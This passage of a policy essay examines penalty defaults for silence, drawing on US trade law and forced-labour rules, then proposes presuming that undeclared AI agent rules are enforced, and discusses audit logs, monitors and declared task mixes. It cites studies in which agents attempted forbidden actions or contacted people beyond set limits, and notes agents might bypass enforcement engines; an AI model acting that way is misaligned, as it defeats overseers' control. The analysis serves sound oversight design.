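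The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat its code of practice in a similar way. A provider that doesn't sign should explain how it complies with the AI Act, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission at least has staff to read the answers. A drafter can help them by requiring each explanation to state which provision the provider departs from, why, what it does instead and what evidence shows that the substitute works, and by treating an explanation that lacks any of these as silence.

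### Adverse facts available

Trade law has the most developed adverse default. A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price at home. An importing country can charge an antidumping duty equal to the difference. To calculate the duty, the US Department of Commerce needs the foreign company's sales and cost records. It has no power to subpoena them, so, like an AI overseer, it depends on what companies choose to send.

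Its main tool is a set of rules known as "adverse facts available", which appears in the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*. Together with a companion section on defective answers, it works as follows:

1. Commerce sends the company a questionnaire with a deadline. In one case before the Court of International Trade, the covering letter warned a Malaysian company that failing to respond could lead to adverse inferences.
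2. If an answer is deficient, Commerce must promptly tell the company what is wrong with it.
3. The company gets a chance to correct or explain the deficiency, as far as the timetable allows.
4. If necessary information is still missing, late or impossible to verify, Commerce fills the gap with other facts. This doesn't yet imply any blame.
5. Commerce decides whether the company failed to cooperate "by not acting to the best of its ability". Only this finding allows an adverse inference.
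6. Commerce chooses the substitute facts. It may pick ones that hurt the company, including claims in the petition that started the case, and it may use the highest duty rate from any stage of proceedings under the same order.
7. Commerce checks second-hand facts against independent sources as far as practicable, though it need not recheck a rate that it applied at another stage of the same proceeding.

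The *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, usually called the Anti-Dumping Agreement, requires a similar procedure of all World Trade Organization (WTO) members. Article 6.8 lets an authority decide on the facts available when a company withholds necessary information or significantly impedes the investigation. As safeguards, Annex II requires the authority to specify what it needs and warn the company at the outset, give reasons when it rejects evidence, and hear the company's explanation. The authority should not reject imperfect information from a company that did its best, and it should treat second-hand information with "special circumspection". Under the annex, a company that withholds information may still end up worse off than one that cooperated. Members disagree about how much worse, and in 2021 a WTO panel ruled against the United States over several of the duty rates it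 had set this way for Korean steel and transformers.

The distinction between steps 4 and 5 is most worth copying. A developer that lost its training records in a fire leaves the same gap as one that refuses to hand them over, but an overseer could use a neutral outside estimate of computing power for the first developer and the highest plausible estimate for the second. The test for non-cooperation is also stricter than it sounds. A US appeals court held in 2003 that a company must do the maximum it is able to do, and that carelessness or poor record-keeping is no excuse. Under a test like this, an AI developer couldn't excuse its silence by saying it never kept logs.

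The purpose of the inference is close to the condition that honesty should leave a party no worse off than silence. According to an official explanation of the statute, reproduced by the Court of International Trade, the inference is meant to ensure that a party doesn't do better by failing to cooperate than by cooperating fully.

An Indonesian case shows how much an adverse inference can add to a duty. Asia Pacific Fibers, a manufacturer of polyester yarn, had answered Commerce's questions, and Commerce used its figures in the preliminary decision. Because of the pandemic, Commerce then checked those figures with another questionnaire instead of visiting the factory. It was dissatisfied with the result and switched to adverse facts for everything, which gave a duty of 26.07 percent, according to the Court of International Trade. The company sued, arguing that the checking procedure was unreasonable.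 Trade Law Daily's *CIT Sustains AD Rate Slash for Ribbon Exporter After Commerce Drops AFA* (2024) reports that after the court sent the case back, Commerce used the company's own figures, under protest, and the rate fell to 9.2 percent. On yarn worth $1 million, the duty is $260,700 with the inference and $92,000 without it.

Such comparisons are rare because Commerce seldom calculates the second figure, and since 2015 the statute has not required it to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated. This company also wasn't silent, so its case is better evidence of the size of the penalty than of the penalty's effect on companies deciding whether to answer.

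### When the inference is out of proportion

In 2020 Commerce was reviewing the duty on steel nails from Oman. Lawyers for Oman Fasteners, a manufacturer, missed a 5 p.m. deadline by 16 minutes. Five weeks later Commerce staff noticed and rejected the whole response, according to the appeal ruling on FindLaw. They treated everything in it as missing and, as the law blog Notice & Comment describes, adopted the 154.33 percent rate that American nail producers had proposed.

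The company's previous rate had been 1.65 percent. The trade court temporarily restored it, and Commerce found no dumping in its next review, according to a company filing covered by Trade Law Daily (2024). The Federal Circuit held in *Oman Fasteners, LLC v. US* (2025) that Commerce had abused its discretion. Other lawyers may have learned from the 154.33 percent rate to file early, but the rate had little to do with what the company charged for its nails.

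In August 2025 the same court threw out a judgment that had upheld a 160 percent duty on silicon metal from Kazakhstan. Judge Prost (2025), writing for the majority over one dissent, noted that the company, Tau-Ken Temir, had filed 1 hour and 41 minutes late. The company's argument about incentives applies well beyond trade. Trade Law Daily's *Commerce Killed Incentive to Cooperate With AFA Rate Over Late Filing* (2023) quotes the company's claim that once Commerce had rejected the submission, the Kazakh government had no "reason or incentive" to keep cooperating, because nothing it did could have prevented the rate.

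An adverse default encourages people to disclose information only while disclosure can still lift the default. If a regulator refuses to read an AI developer's risk assessment because it arrived a day late, the regulator enforces its deadline but doesn't get the information. Accepting the assessment and charging a small fine for lateness would be a better way to enforce the deadline and get the information.

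### The forced-labour presumption

US law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officers used to need evidence about particular goods before they could stop them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026), they stopped nothing between 2000 and 2015, when the law also exempted goods that American producers couldn't supply in sufficient quantity. Congress removed that exemption in 2015 and, with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, reversed the burden of proof for goods from one region.

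The Department of Homeland Security's *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods Mined* (2025) explains that, since June 2022, the act has required customs to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or by a company on a government list. The list had 144 companies in August 2025. To rebut the presumption, an importer must comply fully with official guidance, answer customs' questions completely and provide "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods involved no forced labour, according to the law firm Akin Gump. This standard of proof is well above the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case.

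The rule is this harsh for two reasons. Forced labour in Xinjiang is a state programme, so the share of violators among silent suppliers is probably high, and inspectors can't work there independently. In the inequality, *r* is large and no less burdensome method would reveal which suppliers are innocent.

Importers can answer in two ways, according to *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), which describes customs guidance from June 2026. An importer can ask for an applicability review and show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. Or it can accept that the law applies and ask for an exception, which requires clear and convincing evidence. The importer has 30 days to respond to a detention notice if customs only suspects a connection, and 180 days to protest if customs has determined that there is one and excluded the goods. An AI regime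 would need the same two routes, because showing that a rule doesn't cover a model requires different evidence from showing compliance with it.

From June 2022 to July 2025, customs detained 16,755 shipments worth $3.69 billion, according to Parks of the American Association of Exporters and Importers. It turned away 10,274 of them (61 percent) and released 5,783 (35 percent), with the rest presumably still pending. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) puts the release rate at about 6.5 percent of the roughly 7,325 shipments stopped in fiscal year 2025. Together, these figures imply that customs released about half of the shipments it stopped in earlier years. Nobody outside the government can tell how many importers rebutted the presumption, because the published data combine their releases with releases of goods that turned out to be out of scope.

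The Congressional Research Service gives a much larger, more recent total of about 42,000 detained shipments as of March 2026, but most of the increase is probably due to a change in counting. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) now counts each import transaction as a separate shipment, and their total value had risen only to $3.9 billion.

The presumption seems to have made companies look for facts they had been content not to know. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* cites a 2023 KPMG survey in which 69 percent of companies were checking their suppliers against the government list. It also describes BBC tests of tomato paste labelled as Italian, which found Chinese tomatoes in some of the paste sold in Britain and the EU but in none of the samples from American shops. The difference is suggestive, but so small a sample can't rule out other explanations.

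An example in the CSIS report shows the rule's strength and limits. After the government listed a Chinese maker of car parts in December 2023, a German carmaker told customs that its cars contained the company's parts and got permission to replace them in port. Congress later reported that other carmakers with the same supplier appeared not to have come forward. They may have hoped nobody would check.

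A presumption has no effect unless somebody enforces it by stopping shipments. In a letter to the government, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and other members of Congress complained that the average number of shipments stopped each month had fallen from 1,062 between November 2024 and March 2025 to 224 between April and August. They quoted a press report that companies "know that enforcement is down" and were giving less priority to removing forced labour from their supply chains.

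Importers have also had trouble rebutting the presumption. International Trade Today's *Importers Say CBP Often Silent on Why UFLPA Detentions Were Overturned* (2023) describes an importer whose goods customs refused because it had "failed to request exception". According to its broker, the importer had asked for one, and customs declined to correct the notice. In September 2026, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Chris Smith (2026) still asked the government what evidence an importer needs. If nobody knows how to rebut a presumption, it is in practice a ban, and the people it covers have little reason to gather evidence.

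### Self-incrimination

In the United States, the right to silence gives companies little protection against adverse defaults. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that a corporation can't invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and in 1988 it held that an employee who keeps a company's records can't withhold them to avoid self-incrimination. Individuals can refuse to testify against themselves, and a prosecutor may not invite a criminal jury to hold a defendant's silence against them. In civil cases, however, *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976) allows an adverse inference when someone refuses to answer the evidence against them.

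EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a violation, but can't make it admit the violation. *DB v Consob* (2021) gave individuals stronger protection. The court held that a regulator may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties harsh enough to count as criminal. This right to silence doesn't excuse stalling or refusing to turn up.

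A drafter can stay within all of these rules by applying the default to the company and asking it for facts. In Europe, at least, the overseer can safely ask "How many times did an agent leave its test environment last quarter?" but not "Did you breach your duty to control your agents?" The overseer should also keep any presumption out of criminal trials. A manager who fears that signing a declaration would incriminate them personally should be able to refuse. The company would then have to find another signatory or bear the consequences of silence.

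### Compelled speech

American companies can also object that a duty to declare violates the First Amendment, which protects against forced speech as well as censorship. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies express views on contentious political questions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them. A few weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material.

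The second decision is more worrying for AI, since a developer could argue that its risk assessments are opinions too. But courts are much more lenient towards laws that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The date of an incident, the computing power used in training and the score on a named test should all qualify. A developer's estimate of the chance that its model will help someone make a biological weapon is harder to classify, though it is arguably an engineering judgement, unlike a definition of hate speech. A regime would therefore risk less in court if it attached its harshest default to missing facts and a milder one to missing judgements.

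A presumption also has to be reasonable. In US civil cases, a legislature may tell courts to presume one fact from another only if there is some rational connection between them. If a silent developer is known to have spent $500 million on chips, it is reasonable to presume that its largest model crossed a computing threshold. A presumption that every developer who failed to file a form had a serious incident that month would be much harder to defend.

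### Trade secrets

Developers often say they can't answer because the information is a trade secret. That is a good reason to withhold it from the public, but usually a poor reason to withhold it from the overseer. In antidumping cases, companies hand over their prices and costs, the public gets a summary, and the opposing side's lawyers can read the full version under a court-like order not to reveal it. SB 53's rules on redaction and private reporting also treat the public and the overseer separately. A default for silence should therefore apply when the overseer doesn't receive the information, not simply because the published version has gaps.

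The overseer also has to keep its promises. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency planned to use and disclose its test data. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for data the company had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data submitted after Congress had changed the law, because the company then knew how the data could be used and disclosed. An AI regulator that wants to publish part of what it receives should say so before it asks for the information.

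### Small deployers who didn't know

A clinic that buys a chatbot to sort patients' messages may not know which model it uses, what tests the developer ran, or that the clinic has to declare it. An adverse default would punish the clinic for not reporting information it never had.

Trade courts have faced a similar problem with companies that cooperate but can't get answers from others. Trade Law Daily's *Trade Court Says Commerce Didn't Support Use of Partial AFA* (2023) reports that the trade court sent back a 538 percent rate on a Chinese maker of roller bearings in 2023. The company had cooperated fully but its suppliers hadn't, and the Commerce Department had not properly considered whether the company could have made them cooperate. In a later case about Japanese steel, the same judge faulted Commerce for not addressing the limits Japanese law placed on a company's power to collect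 data from its affiliates, according to Trade Law Daily's *Commerce Failed to Show Exporter Didn't Act to Best of Ability* (2024).

The forced-labour rules are much stricter. McAllister and colleagues warn that a gap in one supplier's records can cause an entire request for an exception to fail. That may be tolerable for a large importer that can change suppliers, but a clinic can do little to pressure a frontier developer.

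It is better to ask each party for what it knows. The clinic would declare which product it uses, what it asked the vendor and what it received. If the vendor didn't answer, the adverse default would apply to the vendor. Before applying any default to a small deployer, the overseer should send a plain reminder listing what is missing, because a business that ignores two reminders should be treated differently from one that has never heard of the law.

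### Keeping lies more expensive than silence

As in the California example, a harsher default for silence can make lying the most attractive option. Some laws encourage this by setting a lower penalty for false answers than for silence. The EU's AI Act does so, at least on paper, for high-risk systems. A provider that fails to demonstrate on request that its system meets the requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, while the maximum for a false or misleading reply to an authority is €7.5 million or 1 percent. The real gap may be smaller, because a provider that lies has often broken another rule as well, but a company's lawyers will still notice it. For general-purpose models, the Act sets the same maximum for refusing to answer and for answering falsely. SB 53 also sets the same maximum for missing incident reports and for false statements about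 catastrophic risk.

Setting the same maximum fine for lying and for silence isn't enough if lies are harder to detect. If an overseer notices every missing declaration but only one false declaration in ten, the fine for lying has to be more than ten times the fine for silence to make the expected fine for lying higher.

Empty declarations are a subtler problem, because a company can send ten pages that say nothing false but don't answer the questions. Trade law puts information that the Commerce Department can't verify in the same category as information it never received. An AI regime could likewise treat a statement such as "we take a rigorous and holistic approach to testing" as silence, while still accepting an honest "we don't know" from a developer that shows its test results.

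### Drafting the rule

A complete default has seven elements. The table applies them to a hypothetical rule requiring developers to report each year how much computing power they used for their largest training run.

| Element | What it settles | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who owes a declaration, and when | Every company that offers a model of its own to the public owes one each year |
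| Deadline | When lateness begins | March 1 |
| Notice | What the overseer must send before acting | A letter by March 8 that names the missing figure and the consequence |
| Cure period | How long the party has to put things right | 21 days, with a small fixed fee for lateness |
| Presumption | What the overseer then treats as true | The largest model is above the threshold, so the full duties apply |
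| Route to rebuttal | How the party can escape | Training records, accepted at any time, with a reasoned decision within 30 days |
| Penalty | What silence and lying cost besides | A daily fine for silence and a much larger one for a knowingly false figure |

The trigger for the duty to declare should be something the overseer can see without the company's help. If only companies above the computing threshold had to declare, a company could avoid the duty by keeping quiet about its computing power, which the rule is meant to reveal.

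The presumption should cover only the missing fact. If a company won't disclose its computing power, the overseer has reason to treat its model as large, but not to conclude that the model is dangerous or that the company has hidden an incident. Commerce set the wrong rate for Oman Fasteners partly because it responded to one late document by replacing everything it knew about the company.

"More likely than not" is usually a sufficient standard of proof. The clear and convincing standard makes sense when most silent parties are probably violators and a mistake in their favour would be very harmful. Neither is obviously true of a company that forgot to report a figure. A lower standard also gives the company more reason to produce the records.

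The regime also needs a rule for the regulator's silence. In the invented scheme, if the regulator hasn't decided on a rebuttal after 30 days, the presumption is suspended until it does. By then the company has handed over its records, so it is in much the same position as a drug company whose 30 days have run out.

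## Agent deployments that do not say whether their rules are enforced

A company that runs an AI agent usually writes rules for it, such as "never email customer records outside the firm" or "get a person's approval before paying an invoice". The same written rule can be *enforced*, meaning the company's software blocks a forbidden action before it happens, or *observed*, meaning the software lets the action through and records it.

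Suppose an auditor discovers that an agent has emailed customer records to a stranger. If the company had promised to block such emails, it broke its promise. If it had promised only to record them, and the email is in the log, it kept its promise. If it published a rule against such emails without mentioning blocking or recording, the auditor can't tell whether it broke a promise.

### Before the action or after it

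*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes both modes. In prospective mode, a program called a policy engine sits between the agent and its tools. It receives each action the agent proposes, estimates the chance that the action breaks a rule, and can stop it. The estimate takes into account everything the agent has done so far in the task, because steps that are harmless separately can add up to a violation. For example, it may be fine for an agent to read a customer database or send an email, but an email sent straight after a database query could be a leak. In retrospective mode, the engine receives the log afterwards and can only raise an alarm.

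Kaptein and colleagues rank prospective mode higher because retrospective mode can't satisfy laws that require prevention. But a company that rents an agent from a supplier may get logs and no way to intercept the agent's actions, so it can offer only observation. Even where rules are enforced, an agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the enforcement engine.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reserves blocking for rules that meet four conditions: the software can see the event before it happens, the rule is clear enough to apply, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. A limit on payments easily meets all four. "Be considerate to customers" is not clear enough, so a company is not at fault if it only monitors compliance with that rule.

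Companies also run a rule for a while without enforcing it to find out whether it misfires. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered policy controls for agents to all its customers since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer can put a new rule in log-only mode and count the requests it would have decided differently. Each rule has its own switch for this mode and the whole engine has another, which takes precedence, as AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains. A company could therefore truthfully declare all its rules "active" while its engine blocks nothing. A useful declaration gives, for each rule, the mode that results from both switches. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) goes further and labels each approval to show reviewers whether the software could have paused the action or was only notified afterwards.

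Auditors can't tell whether an agent's rules are enforced from how often it tries to break them. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six AI models tasks in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, with prompts designed to draw them into forbidden actions. They ran the tasks with no monitoring, with monitoring only, and with rules enforced by blocking. Enforcement made no detectable difference to how often the models attempted forbidden actions. The largest gap for any model was 4.5 percentage points, though the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Under ordinary instructions, enforcement did cut the share of runs that exposed personal data, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model.

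An auditor can learn more about what the software was doing from the number of forbidden actions that went through, but that number still doesn't show what the company had promised.

### The presumed-enforcement rule

An oversight regime could judge an undeclared deployment as if its operator had promised to enforce its rules. No published standard or evaluation appears to contain this approach, so it is a proposal, and the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives.

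Some software has a similar default. AI Agent Assembly's *EnforcementMode*, a documentation page for its agent-control toolkit, sets the mode to "enforce" unless whoever registers the agent asks for "observe". Individual AWS policies also enforce by default. For the policy engine as a whole, AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists the mode as a required field, although the company's guide describes enforcing as the default. Other products do the opposite. Lumen, a tool that checks how a firm's staff use AI, starts out only monitoring, and Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* tells administrators that enforcing is "never a default". These settings determine what a program does when someone leaves a field blank, but they don't settle what the deployer owes to customers or an overseer.

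The nearest evaluation is a simulation of a small Hong Kong asset manager by Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*. An agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to marketing. One version of its instructions stated these limits, and the other said only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then pressed it six times to reach more people. The agent contacted people outside the limits in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions stated them and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first group, a figure that matches a milder version with three messages.)

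Voroshilov scored both versions against the same limits, because the firm's legal duties didn't depend on what it had told its agent. Presumed enforcement likewise doesn't lower the standard for a company that left something out. But it is harder to justify, because it holds the deployer to a promise it never made, whereas the limits in the simulation came from the law.

### Twenty breaches in three deployments

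In a hypothetical example, three companies each run an agent that logs 1,000 actions in a month, 20 of which break a written rule and are not blocked. The first company declared that it enforces the rule, the second declared that it observes the rule, and the third declared nothing. The table counts a finding each time a company failed to block an action that it had promised, or is presumed to have promised, to block.

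| What the company declared | How the overseer reads it | Findings | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Enforced | 20 | None |
| Observation | Observed | 0 | 20 breaches on record, and fewer permitted uses |
| Nothing | Observed, or left out of the audit | 0 | None |
| Nothing | Unresolved | 0 | One open item |
| Nothing | Enforced, by presumption | 20 | Fewer permitted uses until it declares |

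The three agents behaved identically. But if the overseer treats silence as observation or leaves the silent company out, the silent company ends the month with the best record and the company that promised the most ends with the worst. Anyone who ranks deployers by findings will therefore rank them backwards. Even the company that openly declared observation does worse than the silent one, because it accepted limits on what its agent may do.

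Treating silence as unresolved is more accurate, but it produces one open item whether the log holds 20 breaches or 200. The overseer can improve on this by listing the breaches under that item. Under the presumption of enforcement, 20 breaches produce 20 findings whether the operator promised enforcement or said nothing, so silence no longer improves the record.

The regulator can still pursue breaches of the law, whatever a company declared about blocking. If the 20 actions were emails that violated a privacy statute, the regulator can pursue all three companies.

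### Declaring before the log exists

Deployers have to declare enforcement or observation before the period that the auditor examines. Otherwise they will check their logs before choosing. Suppose 100 companies can choose their mode at the end of the month, and half of them have clean logs. Those 50 declare enforcement and the other 50 declare observation. The auditor records no findings, and every company that declared enforcement appears to have kept its promise.

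Deployers can also change modes during a deployment. AWS customers can move an enforced policy back to log-only, and the change takes effect within seconds. The overseer should therefore judge each action by the mode on file at the time. If a company declares enforcement and files a switch to observation mid-month, and 12 of its 20 breaches came before the switch, it gets 12 findings.

A company can be allowed to turn off its block immediately, since a faulty block may be stopping legitimate work. In tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, the rules fired on 3.8 percent of legitimate tasks overall and on 14.2 percent for one model. But the limits on permitted uses must take effect at the same time, or a company could turn off its block for an afternoon to make risky payments.

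If a company declares late, the presumption stops applying to it from then on, so it has a reason to declare even after the auditor has called. To avoid the presumption for the past month, it would need evidence dated before the month began, such as a contract that told customers the rules were for monitoring only. A record of its software settings wouldn't be enough, because it would prove only that the software wasn't blocking anything, which the 20 breaches already suggest, and wouldn't show what the company had told people.

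### Giving observation a price

If declaring observation brings no restrictions, everyone will declare it, because it removes any risk of a finding against them for failing to block an action. The obvious restriction is on what the agent may be used for. An observed agent could read documents and draft messages, but it could not make payments, delete records or write to outsiders, because a review of the log would come too late to stop those actions. It could still prepare a payment for a person to send.

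Ignoring the cost of running the block, suppose each finding brings a $1,000 fine and the wider uses are worth $10,000 a month. A company that expects 20 breaches to get past its block would pay $20,000 in fines if it declared enforcement, so it declares observation. A company that expects 2 would pay $2,000 and keep the $10,000, so it declares enforcement. The declarations therefore distinguish reliable blocks from leaky ones. If the wider uses were worth nothing, both companies would declare observation.

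The silent company shouldn't get the wider uses either. If it did, it would get everything it could get by declaring enforcement, without the paperwork, and careful companies would have no reason to file. With the limits in place, the company that expects 2 breaches gives up $10,000 by staying silent, and the company that expects 20 pays $20,000 in fines it could have avoided by declaring observation.

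Delay is probably a minor drawback of enforcement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Blocking legitimate work is likely to be a much bigger drawback.

### Testing the declared mode

Once enforcement brings privileges, some companies will declare it falsely, whether deliberately or by mistake. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated checker that its operator switched from observing to enforcing. The reports then carried a label stating that the checker's verdicts affected the scores, but the software added the verdicts after building the scoring prompt, so the scores stayed identical, byte for byte. An audit caught the fault on the first day. Earlier, the operator had found that the checker's launcher never loaded the file containing the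 mode setting, so turning enforcement on would have changed nothing.

An auditor can test whether an agent's rules are enforced by having the agent attempt a harmless forbidden action, such as sending an email to a dummy address, and seeing whether the software stops it. If the company declared that the rules were enforced and the software doesn't stop the action, the declaration was wrong, even if the settings page shows enforcement turned on.

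A claim of zero breaches needs checking too. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a tool its author wrote to count violations in the files it scanned. The tool reported a pass when it found none, even if it had skipped every file. A deployer that reports no breaches should therefore say how many actions its software checked. If it checked none, the report leaves open whether any breaches occurred.

### The case for an undecidable verdict

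The main alternative to the presumption is for the auditor to call the claim "undecidable" and name the missing record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach with the example of a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email. To be checkable, the claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a decision rule. The firm and the auditor agree on all of this before anyone reads a log.

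A firm's policy requires an approval on its authorization server before its agent sends any external email with an attachment. The agent sends one such email, and the firm then loses the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No record of an approval survives, but there may have been one, so calling the email a violation could be false. Zhao and colleagues rule that whether the email broke the policy is undecidable, name the lost log as the missing evidence, and record its loss as a separate record-keeping finding.

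They also prove that an auditor who never wants to be wrong must decline to answer when the records don't settle the question. The same records could survive whether a person approved the email or nobody did. Any procedure that relies on those records must treat both cases alike, so a definite answer would be wrong in one of them. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) derives a minimum error rate for a similar problem, approving updates to agents. If a procedure declines to answer with probability *r*, its error rate is at least (1 − *r*)/2 in at least one of the two cases. That minimum is 50 percent if the procedure always answers and 40 percent if it declines 20 percent of the time.

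This argument is strong when the missing item is a fact about what happened, but records also disappear without bad intent. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, written for an agent toolkit, has the software discard the oldest waiting events when its queue fills up, though the software must count what it discards. An auditor who treated every such gap as a violation would produce many false findings.

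The silent company in the invented case, by contrast, has a complete log, and everyone agrees that 20 actions broke the rule and went through. The auditor lacks only a standard for judging them. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a claim with no such standard fails before the auditor reads any records. Presuming enforcement supplies the standard in advance, without requiring the auditor to guess what happened. A regime can therefore presume enforcement when a company hasn't declared a mode, and still answer "undecidable" when a record of the events is missing.

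### When missing logs pay

A company can benefit from missing logs if the penalty for an undecidable verdict is smaller than the penalties for the findings it replaces. Suppose a company faces 20 findings at $1,000 each, and all 20 depend on one approval log. If the log disappears and the overseer charges $1,000 for a single record-keeping finding, the company saves $19,000. The penalty for a lost log has to grow with the number of actions the log covered to remove this incentive.

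A company can get the same result less visibly by designing a log that omits the inconvenient field from the start. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log holds. If no entry shows who approved an action, nobody can check a rule about approvals. Microsoft's draft makes the approver's identity optional and forbids verifiers from counting its absence against anyone. It also builds a favourable default into the log by making the result of an action optional in one type of entry and filling in "success" when the field is blank.

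The overseer can specify the necessary fields before the period starts and treat a log without them as missing. It can also require a second record that the deployer's agent team doesn't control, such as the log of the mail gateway that handles every outgoing email. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agent records. A tamper-evident log kept by the software running the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A tamper-evident log shows whether an entry was changed later, but not whether the software failed to write one.

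When an overseer can't determine whether an agent broke a rule, it doesn't have to let the agent carry on as before. The monitoring method that Behera and Payal propose does not approve an update while it has no data on a group it is supposed to protect. An overseer could likewise record no violation but withhold permission for payments until the company produces a usable log. This would keep the record truthful and remove most of the benefit a company could get from losing its log.

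### Promises nobody made

The most natural objection to presumed enforcement is that nobody should be held responsible for a promise they never made. A company that wrote "our agent should not contact former clients" may have meant it as guidance. If so, and an auditor publishes 20 findings that the company broke a promise to block such messages, those findings are false.

This objection is partly about wording, which the overseer can fix by recording "20 breaches of a rule presumed enforced" without mentioning a promise. It is also about fairness. The presumption is a penalty default, like the rule that made the miller in *Hadley* bear his own lost profits, and it is fair only if the company knew about it and could easily avoid it. The company can avoid it by filing one line, "we observe this rule and do not block", before the month begins. The company also knows its own settings, or can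 look them up, while the auditor may have no access to them. If it still won't file that line after a notice and two reminders, it has a weak case for calling the presumption unfair.

The objection holds when those conditions aren't met. A ten-person firm might install a product like Lumen, leave it in its original monitoring mode and never learn that anyone expects a declaration. Presuming enforcement would hold the firm to something its software was never set up to do. A company that rents an agent may be unable to block anything. In these cases, the auditor should leave the mode unresolved in the first audit, list the breaches and explain the rule, and the presumption should start with the next period. The presumption also shouldn't cover rules that don't meet the conditions for blocking, such as "be considerate to customers", because no sensible reader would take that as a promise that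 software will block rude messages.

### Charging on observed use

A related scheme, in *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), deals with deployers that make a declaration but skew it in their own favour. The deployer declares what share of its agent's work will fall into each kind of task. The auditor tests the agent on that mix and certifies it if the failure rate is low enough. Because the deployer has an incentive to declare mostly easy tasks, the overseer later compares the declared mix with the real traffic and imposes a penalty that grows with the gap between them.

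Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of billing questions and 12 percent of medical questions, and its real traffic is 60 percent billing and 40 percent medical. Its overall failure rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4 percent, which exceeds a permitted maximum of 5 percent. If the deployer declares 90 percent billing, the auditor tests a mix on which the agent fails 2.1 percent of the time. In an audit of 400 tasks that allows 11 failures, this lie raises the chance of passing from under 1 percent to about 86 percent.

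The penalty is a weight λ multiplied by a score. Each real task is recorded as 1 for its actual kind and 0 for every other kind, and its score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the declared shares. The average score is 0.48 for the honest declaration and 0.66 for the false one, so this lie adds 0.18λ to the average penalty. The lie is no longer profitable once λ is nearly five times the certificate's value. An honest deployer with varied traffic still pays an average of 0.48λ, but the overseer could subtract that amount without changing the incentive, because it depends only on the real traffic.

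In simulations of 500 invented deployments, with the value of a certificate set at 1, only 2.4 percent of deployers did best by telling the truth when there was no penalty for lying. When the penalty had a weight of 10, 87.6 percent did, and the chance that a deployment truly above the failure limit would get a certificate fell from 46 percent to 0.2 percent. No finite penalty makes every deployer completely honest, because a small lie raises the chance of passing in proportion to its size while the penalty rises with its square, so a small enough lie can still be worth telling. The overseer can still limit how much failure a certificate hides. These results are mathematical and simulated, so they don't show how real companies would respond.

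The scheme works only if someone other than the deployer can see the traffic, and deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores. It also assumes that every deployer files a task mix. If a deployer doesn't, the equivalent of presumed enforcement would be to test its agent only on its hardest kind of task, which in the example means a failure rate of 12 percent. The same traffic data would help to police the limits on observed agents, since a platform that carries an agent's payments can see them.

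## Developers and systems that do not say which rules apply to them

A system can escape review altogether if its owner never tells the regulator that the law covers it. Regulators work from a list of the companies and products they oversee, and most products are listed because their makers report them.

AI laws generally leave it to the company to decide first whether the law applies to it. This is hard to avoid, because the company knows what it built and no regulator can examine every program on sale. But complying costs the company money, so it has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

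### Exempting a system from the high-risk class

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A system built for one of them counts as high-risk unless its provider, the company that sells it or puts it into use under its own name, concludes otherwise. Article 6(3), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows an exemption if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does at least one of the following:

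- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepares the ground for an assessment that somebody else will make

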